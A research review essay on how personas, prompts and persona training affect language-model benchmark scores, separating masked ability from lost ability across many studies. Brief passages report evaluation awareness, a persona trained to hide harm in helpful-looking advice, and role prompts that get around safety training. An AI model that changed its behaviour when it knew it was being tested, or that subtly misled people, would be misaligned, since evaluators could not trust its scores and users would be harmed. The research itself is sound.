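Linguists and cognitive scientists have an older distinction between competence, the underlying knowledge, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued for applying this distinction to machines. A machine may fail a test because it lacks some capacity or because of a superficial obstacle in the test, so researchers comparing machines with people should make the conditions fair to both.

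Researchers can observe maximal performance as a score under stated conditions, but they have to infer competence.

Hu and Levy proposed observing something closer to competence by reading a model's next-token probabilities directly, without asking it a question. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher could instead quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next, but a correct answer would then depend on the model's ability to report its predictions as well as on the predictions themselves.

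The study compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions, using three models from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing a plausible ending (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each task was tested with three ways of asking. Reading the probabilities directly gave the best results, with a few exceptions in word prediction and plausibility. The further the question was from simple next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the direct measurements. Models that performed above chance also judged grammar more accurately when the question showed both sentences together than when it showed one at a time.

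Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They suggested treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence and its answers to prompts as performance. The study's figures are now mainly of historical interest, because it included no chat models, no worked examples and no reasoning before the answer. The argument still applies when a developer gives access to the probabilities, but many companies restrict that access.

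Direct measurement can show that a model favours a correct sentence over an incorrect one, but it can't show that the model would write a good diagnosis from a patient's history. Persona training also changes the weights, so the measured probabilities are not an unaltered record of the original model's knowledge.

### What it takes to have a capability

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. They define "trying" in a way that doesn't require the model to have desires. Requiring reliable success excludes lucky answers. A model can also have a capability that it never uses, because the definition concerns what would happen if it tried.

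A model that succeeds only after fine-tuning is a hard case for any such account, because it is unclear whether the model had the capability before. Suppose a model scores 25% on four-option medical questions, the score expected from guessing. An evaluator then fine-tunes it on 50 medical questions with their correct answer letters, and it scores 80% on a thousand new questions about unrelated diseases.

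One view is that the distinction carries over, because fine-tuning only brought out a capability the model already had. Another is that it does not, because fine-tuning changed the weights and so produced a different model. On the second view, the original model could acquire the capability but did not yet have it, just as someone who could learn French does not yet speak it.

The training examples could hardly supply the facts needed to answer hundreds of new questions. A correct letter out of four carries at most 2 bits, so 50 letters carry at most 100 bits. The questions also contain some medical information, but not much about diseases they never mention. The model therefore almost certainly had most of the medical knowledge before this training, and it is reasonable to say that it did not use that knowledge to answer questions in this format.

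The same argument is weaker for skills that follow a short rule. Fifty examples could teach a model a simple cipher it had never seen, and it would then decode any number of new messages. The jump in score would look just as sudden, but the model would have learned a new skill.

The training also needs a limit. With enough data and computation, developers could train almost any large network to do medicine, even one with random weights, but it would be absurd to say that the random network could already do it. The word "try" doesn't set this limit by itself, so an evaluator has to state how much training the permitted conditions include, as the definition of maximal performance already requires. The answer may then differ between users, because a hospital that can only type into a chat window gets the 25%.

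### One model is not a sample of people

Most studies of typical and maximal performance in people report a correlation between the two, such as the pooled estimate of 0.42. Ye and colleagues note that psychological tests measure differences between individuals, and that a score is interpreted by comparing it with the scores of a representative group.

A single language model provides no group of subjects across which to correlate typical and maximal scores. An evaluator could use many models instead, but the result would depend heavily on which ones were included. Models are also not independent in the way that unrelated people are, because developers often build several from the same original. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, share an underlying model, and it is unclear whether they should count as one subject or two. An evaluator could also correlate scores across questions, but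 that would only show whether the same questions are hard under both conditions.

In exchange, evaluators can repeat a test from an identical starting state, which psychologists can't. A person who takes a test twice remembers it, and may be bored or better practised the second time. An evaluator can ask a model a question, discard the conversation and ask again with one sentence changed. Apart from the randomness of sampling, any difference comes from that sentence. Repetition also reduces the noise. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, 100 independent attempts will estimate that rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. By comparison, the price-search experiment had only five observed minutes per person.

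This advantage applies only while the model stays the same. Developers update their products, and a later version's training data may include the test questions. Fine-tuning also changes the thing the evaluator wants to measure, although the evaluator can compare the fine-tuned model directly with a saved copy of the original.

Training may change evaluation awareness along with ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines this awareness in six models with public weights and tracks it across the training stages of the Olmo 3 models, from the base model to the version that reasons before answering. If persona training made a model more or less likely to treat a prompt as a test, its score could change even if its ability did not. Comparing the original and persona-trained models is therefore safer if the evaluator explicitly tells both the same thing about the test's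 purpose.

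## How could a persona hold back ability that a model still has?

A language model predicts what a particular kind of writer would write next, and some writers know less than the model does or leave out much of what they know. A persona can therefore lower a score without removing anything from the weights. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the prompt and leave the weights fixed. If a model in these experiments reliably gets a question wrong in character and right out of character, the persona has masked its ability without damaging it.

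### From many possible writers to one character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues gives an account of how this could happen, in roughly four steps:

1. The writers that the network learns to imitate in pretraining include experts, children and people who are confidently wrong. To continue a weak student's essay well, it has to predict the student's mistakes.
2. When the network first has to write an assistant's reply, many characters could fit the part. The assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative, and the network in effect gives each possibility some probability.
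3. Each post-training example acts as evidence. Characters who would have written the example reply become more probable, and the others become less so.
4. In use, the model writes what the resulting mix of characters would write. The prompt and the conversation can still shift the mix.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a score could fall in this way. Suppose the mix contains only a doctor, who answers 95% of medical questions correctly, and a layperson, who answers 40% correctly. If the two are equally probable, the expected score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40, or about 0.68. The developer then trains the model on a vague, chatty reply that the layperson is three times as likely to write as the doctor. By Bayes' rule, the odds of doctor to layperson move from 1:1 to 1:3, so the doctor's probability falls to 0.25 and the expected score falls to 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.40, or about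 0.54. The network can still write the doctor's answers, and a prompt that made the doctor more probable would raise the score again. Real networks don't keep a tidy list of characters, so this calculation isn't a way to predict their scores.

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it said there were 38 US states. The training examples were about birds, but they suggested a writer from another era, who would give a different number of states. The wrong answer doesn't prove that the modern figure survived in the weights. To show that it did, a researcher would have to get the model to produce it, for instance with a prompt that sets the conversation in the present.

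Habits can also override an answer the model has already worked out. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its reasoning, the model concluded that this was correct, but it began its visible reply by calling the sum incorrect, and only then corrected itself. The researchers attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because such questions look like tricks. A marking scheme based only on the first word would have recorded a failure, even though the model had worked out the sum correctly.

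If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not know the right figure. Marks and colleagues use this example to explain odd mistakes by chatbots, but it also illustrates the difference between a model whose persona hides an ability and a model that lacks it. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone which explanation is right, but might find out by asking the author to write a physicist's lines.

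A persona can also raise performance. Base models learn from a lot of good and bad code. Marks and colleagues say that these models can write high-quality code but often don't, because it isn't always the most probable continuation. Training the model to act as a competent programmer makes high-quality code more probable.

This account leaves open the possibility that some drops after persona training are real losses of ability rather than masking. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the exact syntax for calling a company's tools, and they say the extent to which it only draws out existing ability is "very poorly understood". They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. If post-training can change a model's weights enough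 to add a skill, it can presumably also remove one.

### Traces of a persona inside the network

As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that tracks a trait. To find one for "evil", researchers have a model write passages in which a character is evil and others in which the character is harmless. They average the activations over each set and subtract:

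persona vector = average activations (evil) − average activations (harmless)

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering, should make the text more evil.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. They studied the traits evil, sycophantic (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), impolite and humorous. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. The vectors kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Even so, vectors from early pretraining could steer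 the finished assistant.

Post-training changed how strongly the vectors worked without erasing them. Training on example replies weakened the impolite vector, and later training on preferences between replies weakened the evil and sycophantic ones. A second model, Apertus-8B, showed broadly the same pattern, except that most of the earlier evil vectors had almost no effect on its finished version.

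None of the four traits Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied is a skill, and they measured how strongly the text expressed a trait, not whether it was accurate. If skills did behave like these traits, persona training would mostly reduce their expression and leave them recoverable. But diagnosing an illness probably draws on many facts and procedures throughout the network, and there is little reason to expect one direction to control them all. The traits' early appearance in pretraining isn't evidence about skills either, since a model can show hostility after 0.22% of its pretraining, long before it can do much else.

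The assistant's default character can also be located in a model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles. The activations differed between roles mainly in how closely each role resembled the models' ordinary assistant. Evaluators and consultants were near the assistant's end of this axis, and bards and ghosts were near the other. Base models steered towards the assistant's end increasingly described themselves as helpful people such as therapists and consultants. The default persona therefore seems to build on characters that pretraining already associates with competence.

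Lu and colleagues then kept two of the models within this region by correcting their activations whenever these moved too far from the assistant's end. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to get around safety training. Scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, stayed about the same, and some settings raised them slightly.

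This is evidence that keeping a model in its default character barely lowers its scores on ordinary tests, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has no ability beyond what it shows in that character. The researchers chose the strength of the limit partly because it preserved benchmark scores. They also compared the limited model with the normal assistant, which already stays near the default character's end of the axis when answering technical questions. Finding hidden ability would require a character that scores higher than the default.

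The results also suggest that benchmarks may not represent all everyday use. Models stayed close to the default in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message largely determined how close the next reply was to the default. A benchmark question and a message from someone in distress can therefore put the same model into quite different states. Lu and colleagues measured harmful behaviour after drift but not factual accuracy, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

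### Asking a model to play a child

The simplest way to test whether a character can hide ability is to ask a capable model to play an ignorant character. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) did this with ChatGPT and a smaller open model, Vicuna-13B, by adding "If you were a" and a character to the prompt.

In one experiment, the models described 196 types of car in about 45 words each, without naming them. A separate image-recognition system then tried to match photographs to the descriptions, and more informative descriptions led to more correct matches. The system was right about 4% of the time using descriptions ChatGPT wrote as a 2-year-old, and 54.9% of the time using those written as a 20-year-old. The younger character described the noise a car makes and how it feels to ride in one, which applies to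 nearly every car.

The character's age also affected decisions. Vicuna played a ten-turn game in which it had to learn from the payouts which of two slot machines was better. It earned more as its character's age rose towards 20, but age made no significant difference from 20 to 60.

These models are now old, but the experiment still clearly demonstrates masking, because ChatGPT had the same weights whether it was playing a 2-year-old or a 20-year-old. A user who asks for a toddler's description and gets a useless one has received what they asked for, so the result doesn't show that the model failed. Companies don't tell their assistants to act like two-year-olds, so the experiment is relevant to products only if milder instructions, or traits that merely imply limited knowledge, have similar effects.

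Salewski and colleagues also gave Vicuna multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. It scored highest as an expert in the question's subject, lower as an expert in a related subject and lower still as an expert in an unrelated one. The comparison had no condition without a persona, so these results don't establish that personas can raise scores. Even the neutral prompts asked for characters such as a "student" or an "average person", and answering as an average person may itself lower the score.

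### Asking a model to play an expert

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) included the missing baseline in *Playing Pretend*, the fourth Prompting Science Report from the Wharton group that tested tips and threats. They gave six models 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. Each model answered each question 25 times under every prompt. The personas included world-class experts in several fields, a layperson, a young child who mixes things up and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

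On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline in any model. All three low-knowledge personas lowered the accuracy of o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. The only significant gain was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 9.8 percentage points higher with the young child persona. Among dozens of comparisons, one such result could well be due to chance, and Basil and colleagues treat it as a quirk of that model.

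On MMLU-Pro, expert personas brought no significant improvement in five of the six models, and there were nine significant drops. All five expert personas helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The engineering expert, for example, added 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals show masking especially clearly. When the model had the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question (about 42%), usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. The persona had not changed the model's weights, and deleting it from the prompt would bring the answers back.

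The baseline in this study also had something of a persona, since its system prompt described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". An expert label may add little to a model that already has this description and extensive training as a competent assistant.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat more benefit from expertise. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, and no difference was by far the most common result. Llama-3.1-70B improved on the largest share of tasks, 37%, when the persona was a focused expert, such as one in abstract algebra. Gemma-2-27B, as a very narrow expert, did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

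Averaged across all models and tasks, broad expert personas had no significant effect, but focused and narrow ones brought small, significant gains of about 0.8 percentage points for each extra level of specialisation. Part of this gain may not come from the persona, because another model wrote the specialised labels after seeing the question, and a label such as expert in "properties of the ceiling function" also hints at which mathematics the question needs.

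More surprisingly, irrelevant details lowered performance. The researchers told models, for example, that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green. The worst such persona significantly lowered performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of twelve names or six colours exaggerates the effect, since one of them is likely to score low by chance. But the average effects of names and colours were also significantly negative, and models scored lower on average when given a favourite colour than when given a middle-school education.

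The persona selection account doesn't easily explain this result, because liking green has nothing to do with mathematical ability. The model may treat any personal detail in the prompt as a cue for casual chat, or the extra words may distract it. So a lower score under a persona prompt doesn't by itself show that the character's supposed ignorance caused the drop. A control prompt with an irrelevant detail of similar length would help test whether it did.

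Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm, for example by instructing the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of its answer. This helped the two largest models, but the smaller ones mostly got worse. Results from one model may be a poor guide to another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied opinions and choices instead of accuracy in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They found that patterns of persona effects learned from one model rarely helped predict those in another.

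### Prompted personas fade

Most of these experiments used a single question and answer. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed seven models through dialogues of more than 100 rounds as they played fictional characters such as the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. The models' style, knowledge and answers to a personality questionnaire gradually moved away from the character and towards the model's ordinary behaviour, especially when the user was asking for practical help.

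At the start of the dialogues, models in character followed general instructions less well than the same models without a persona. In dialogues about the character's life and tastes, this difference shrank as the character faded, as expected if the persona had been masking ability. But in practical dialogues, the quality of answers rose at first and then fell, with or without a persona. On a stricter test of precise instructions, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions, models in character still did worse than those without a persona in most rounds.

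A prompted persona fades towards the model's default behaviour over a long conversation, so a single-question test can overstate how much the persona lowers performance across the whole conversation. This may not apply to a trained persona, because it is the model's default and there is no better-performing default to return to.

### Instructions to be brief

Product personas are more likely to be concise than childlike. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested how concision affects 17 models by comparing several neutral system prompts with several that asked for short answers, such as "Answer the question briefly". Some of the questions rested on false stories from satirical websites and online forums. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. A panel of three language models judged whether each answer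 resisted the false premise.

Concise instructions significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The likely reason is that a correction usually takes more words than an answer that accepts the premise. If a question treats a satirical story as true and asks for a country, naming one takes a word, but explaining that the story is satire takes a sentence. A model can still give a short correction, such as "That story is satire", but the instruction favors answers that accept the premise. The 20% figure applies to questions designed to mislead, and Le Jeune and colleagues do not show a similar loss on straightforward ones.

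A brevity rule also lowered the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on one evaluation. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. After users complained about quality, the company ran broader evaluations, removing lines of the system prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

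The drop was modest and appeared on only one evaluation, but the cause is unusually clear because the test isolated a single instruction. Limiting the length of text between tool calls could hurt performance in a way that a short final answer does not, because that text can hold a plan or partial result that the model uses in its next step. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems.

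The same account describes a change to the reasoning-effort setting that shows how much a default matters, although the setting is unrelated to character. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, after internal tests found only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon reported that the product seemed less intelligent. They could switch back at any time, and Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most kept the default. The performance they typically got therefore fell, although the best performance available to them had not changed.

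### Is it easier to lower a score than to raise it?

On present evidence, personas probably lower a model's performance more easily than they raise it. Prompting a competent model to act like a toddler can make its answers useless, and milder low-knowledge personas often reduce accuracy, while expert personas usually improve it little or not at all. This is what we would expect if a persona only affects which abilities a model uses. A model playing an ignorant character can leave out anything it knows, but playing an expert can't supply a fact that is missing from its weights.

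How much an expert prompt helps also depends on the model's starting point. Modern assistants have already been extensively trained to answer as a knowledgeable, careful character, so asking for an expert mostly repeats the default. A base model has learned to imitate both good and bad writers, so it has much more to gain. Expert prompts might also help an assistant whose training had pushed it towards a less competent character, but these studies tested general-purpose assistants, so they can't confirm that.

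The comparison between low and high personas is not entirely fair, because it is hard to write a high persona as extreme as a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese. The limits of the scale explain little of the difference in their effects. A model that scores 60% on a four-option test can gain 40 points, but it would lose only 35 by falling to the level of guessing. Some personas do improve scores, as shown by the gains in Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small average benefit of specialised experts.

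For an evaluator looking for masked ability, removing a prompt line that implies ignorance or limits length is a better first step than adding a claim of expertise. If the line caused the low score, deleting it should restore the score. Deleting a prompt can't remove a trained persona, however, because that persona is in the model's weights, and the same training may also have changed the model's knowledge.

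## Does persona training lower benchmark scores?

In published tests on small open models, persona training usually changes benchmark scores by no more than about three percentage points, unless the persona is meant to mislead people. There are exceptions in both directions. The small changes are also weaker evidence that the models kept their abilities than they first appear, because one of the main studies never let the models answer in their own words, and in another, some scores were so low before training that a serious loss could have gone unnoticed.

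### Three personas on five benchmarks

Maiya and colleagues applied their recipe of written statements, in-character answers from a teacher and self-description to the assistants Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B (8B means 8 billion weights). They ran benchmarks on three of their eleven personas. The flourishing persona tells hard truths for the good of humanity, the loving one is gentle and validates people's feelings, and the misaligned one hides harm in advice that looks helpful.

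The benchmarks cover knowledge of 57 academic subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC Challenge), choosing a plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), working out which noun an ambiguous sentence refers to (WinoGrande) and answering questions that invite a common misconception (TruthfulQA). The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC | MMLU |
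|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama, flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama, loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama, misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen, loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
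| Qwen, misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Gemma, flourishing | 44.5 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Gemma, loving | 46.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma, misaligned | 35.8 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training does not degrade capability, and that the only notable reductions came from the misaligned persona. This is doubtful for Llama, because all ten scores for its two benign personas fell, by an average of 2.4 points for the flourishing persona and 1.3 for the loving one. For Qwen and Gemma, some scores rose and others fell.

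The MMLU scores are too imprecise to show whether persona training lowers them, because their published standard errors are between 3.1 and 3.6 points. Llama's score fell by 3.3 points with the flourishing persona. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(3.3² + 3.4²), or about 4.7, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of nearly 13 points to a gain of 6.

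The published errors for MMLU look too large, however. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and HellaSwag about 10,000, yet the error for HellaSwag is only 0.5 points. By the usual formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), a score of 67.4% has a standard error of about 0.4 points on 14,000 questions and about 3 points on 250, roughly the average number for a single MMLU subject. The published figure may therefore be an average of the errors for individual subjects. If so, Llama's fall of 3.3 points is nearly six times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and almost certainly not noise. If the published errors are correct, the test was too imprecise to rule out a loss of several points.

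Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about 7 points with both benign personas, around four times the standard error of the difference. The drop is surprising for a persona built to tell hard truths. Llama's score fell less and Gemma's rose, so the drop isn't a general effect of these personas.

Qwen also gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande with the benign personas, and nearly 8 with the misaligned one. Training it to be loving or to sabotage people presumably didn't make it better at working out what words refer to. More likely, the original model was poorly suited to the test's format, and almost any extra training on conversations would have helped. If so, its original score of 59.5%, on a test where guessing would get 50%, understated what it could do.

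Both benign personas might also have lowered scores more if training had changed more of the network. Maiya and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they suggest that this could partly explain why scores changed so little.

### A persona trained to mislead

Training on the misaligned persona lowered Llama's scores by 13.5 points on MMLU and 17.3 on ARC. Maiya and colleagues think the loss may be intentional, since the persona's written statements call for plausible but misleading advice and many of the training answers were subtly wrong. Qwen's version lost 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than one on MMLU. Its general knowledge seems intact, and the training mostly made tempting falsehoods more probable.

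Llama's lost points could reflect damage or masking, because nobody tried to restore them with a prompt or a little fine-tuning. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on incorrect advice with models fine-tuned on a malicious character's conversation. Incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subject areas, while the malicious character left them almost unchanged. The wrong answers in the misaligned persona's training data may therefore have lowered its scores more than its bad character did.

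### Scores the persona never had to write

The Open Character Training study scored all five of its benchmarks using answer probabilities, much like Hu and Levy's direct measurements. The testing software records the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer. The model writes nothing, so it has no chance to reason, apologise, change the subject or stop after one sentence.

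This makes the scores reasonable evidence about whether persona training damaged the model's knowledge. If a persona-trained model still gives the correct option the highest probability, the knowledge is still in its weights. But the scores are poor evidence about typical performance, because the habits that could mask that knowledge in conversation don't affect them. Maiya and colleagues call the evaluation suitable for an initial investigation and suggest adding programming, creative writing and agentic tasks.

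The study's choice of personas is similarly limited. It reports no benchmark scores for the self-deprecating remorseful persona, the nonchalant one, or an impulsive persona that jumps to conclusions.

A related experiment in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) suggests what such a test might find. Training three small models on a pair of datasets about their competence shifted how often they gave up on hard problems by 10 to 14 percentage points. A model that gives up gets no marks when it has to write an answer, but a test based on probabilities would still score whichever option it found most likely.

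A simple instruction may not be enough to remove a trained persona. Maiya and colleagues gave their models eight instructions to drop the persona, such as one to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to their real identity. Models with a prompted persona often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character, according to a separate program trained to recognise each persona's writing. This measured style, not accuracy, so a trained model could keep its tone and still answer better when asked to reason carefully.

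### Stable benchmarks and shifted judgement

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, did let their models write answers. Their benchmark, SPACE, uses the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire's contrast between Thinking, which favours logic and consistency, and Feeling, which favours empathy and personal values. They trained a Thinking variant and a Feeling variant of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using about 12,000 pairs of contrasting replies. They tested the variants on easy science questions (ARC-Easy), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

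Of the 24 changes in accuracy, 22 were smaller than 1.2 points. The largest was a fall of 2.25 points on BoolQ for the Thinking variant of Llama 3.2 3B, which was also the only change that remained significant in the main analysis after correction for multiple comparisons. Liu and colleagues warn that small changes do not prove equal ability. For example, the Feeling variant of Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.15 points on GSM8K, but the confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.7 points.

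Prompting for the same personality often lowered scores more than training did. ARC-Easy scores fell in all six prompted conditions, by up to 5.65 points. But the trained personas were weaker, so this doesn't mean that training is a safer way to give a model the same persona. On a 46-item questionnaire, Qwen2.5 7B chose the Feeling answer 48% of the time originally, 57% after Feeling training and 96% with a Feeling prompt. Training raised the number of Feeling answers by only four, so a large loss of arithmetic ability would be surprising.

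The trained variants differed far more on tasks that call for judgement. One task was to label indirect replies as yes, no, conditional or unclear. For example, someone invited out might say that they would rather go to bed. Llama 3.2 3B chose "unclear" for 23.9% of replies before persona training, 2.7% after Thinking training and 72.4% after Feeling training.

These labels have reference answers, so the shift affected accuracy as well as style. The original model was right 58.5% of the time, the Thinking variant 70.5% and the Feeling variant 23.6%. Feeling training barely changed this model's scores on the three ability benchmarks, so an evaluator who looked only at those would have missed its 35-point drop in understanding what people mean. The effect varied greatly between models, and the Feeling variant of Qwen2.5 7B lost only about 3 points.

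Much of the Feeling variant's reluctance to give definite answers seems to be masking rather than lost ability. When Liu and colleagues added a prompt asking for objective logic, its share of "unclear" answers fell from 72.4% to 33.2% with no further training, so the model could still give definite readings that it avoided by default. They did not report its accuracy under that prompt, and the additional definite answers may not be correct.

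Personality training also affected how well models followed the required format. On another task, which called for a single label, the original Llama 3.1 8B replied with only the label for 580 of 1,009 items. The Thinking variant did so for 819 and the Feeling variant for only 77, usually because it added an explanation. Liu and colleagues accepted a label followed by an explanation. A stricter rule would have made the Feeling variant's habit of explaining its choices look like a severe loss of ability.

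### When the starting score is too low

The original models' GSM8K scores in SPACE are hard to reconcile with their other results. Qwen2.5 7B scored 15.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B, with fewer than half as many parameters, scored 79.2%, even though Qwen did better on both of the other benchmarks. Qwen's low score is much more likely to come from how the test elicited or graded its answers than from an inability to do arithmetic.

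Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.3% on GSM8K in SPACE, but its baseline score was 39.0% in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026). The baseline prompt in the latter study told the model to answer "directly and concisely", which probably discouraged it from writing out its working. A much longer prompt asking it to be warm raised the score to 64.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detail in this prompt helped structure the model's reasoning.

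| Model | Conditions | GSM8K score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original, no personality prompt | 87.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original, told to be direct and concise | 39.0% | Shi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original, told to be very warm | 64.6% | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original, no personality prompt | 15.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thinking variant, two evaluations | 78.5% and 35.0% | Liu and colleagues |
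| Llama 3.2 3B | Feeling variant, two evaluations | 78.4% and 13.1% | Liu and colleagues |

The two evaluations of the Llama 3.2 3B variants probably give different results because they were scored differently. In the main evaluation, where the variants are level, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any number in the response matched the solution. A response could therefore pass because the right number appeared by accident in its working. In their comparison of trained and prompted personalities, where the Thinking variant is 22 points ahead, they checked only the final number in each response.

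In that second evaluation, adding a personality prompt brought both variants to between 53% and 56%. Whether the prompt asked for Thinking or Feeling made little difference. Both prompts also told the model to follow the required output format exactly, and that instruction may well explain the gain. The Feeling variant gained about 40 points without any change to its weights, so its score of 13.1% without the prompt was a very poor estimate of its arithmetic ability.

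A simple model shows why a stable score is uninformative when the starting point is so low. Let A be the share of problems that a model can solve under good conditions, and let c be the share of those problems for which the test gives it credit. Ignoring lucky guesses:

score = A × c

Suppose Qwen2.5 7B can solve 90% of the problems. A score of 15.5% then means that c is about 0.17. If training reduces A but doesn't change c, only about a sixth of the loss appears in the score. The Feeling variant's score changed by −0.6 points, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to +0.2. A fall of 1.5 points, the lower end of that interval, would correspond to a loss of more than 8 points in what the model can solve.

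The real loss could be even larger. If most of the credit comes from easy problems that need no written working, training could ruin the model's ability to do the hard ones and leave the score at 15.5%. Training can also change c. If a persona made the model somewhat more likely to show its working, c could rise from 0.17 to 0.26, which would completely hide a fall in A from 90% to 60%.

If a model's starting score is 39% because a prompt demanded concision, a chatty persona may also appear to improve its mathematics when it has only counteracted the prompt. The GSM8K results for the two Qwen models in SPACE are therefore almost no evidence of whether they kept their arithmetic ability. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 87%, are much better evidence that it kept its ability.

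### Character from further reading

Some training changes a model's character without using conversations. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, continued pretraining the base model Llama-3-8B on texts from particular fields. They made eleven variants, including a Legal Analyst trained on US court documents and a Health Advisor trained on medical papers and Wikipedia. They gave each variant a personality questionnaire and tested it on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, sorting the benchmarks' subjects into seven groups.

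Almost every score went down. Variants beat the original model in only five of 154 comparisons. Training on specialist text didn't prevent losses in a model's own field. The Health Advisor lost 7.6 points on the health questions in MMLU, and the Legal Analyst lost 3.7 points on law.

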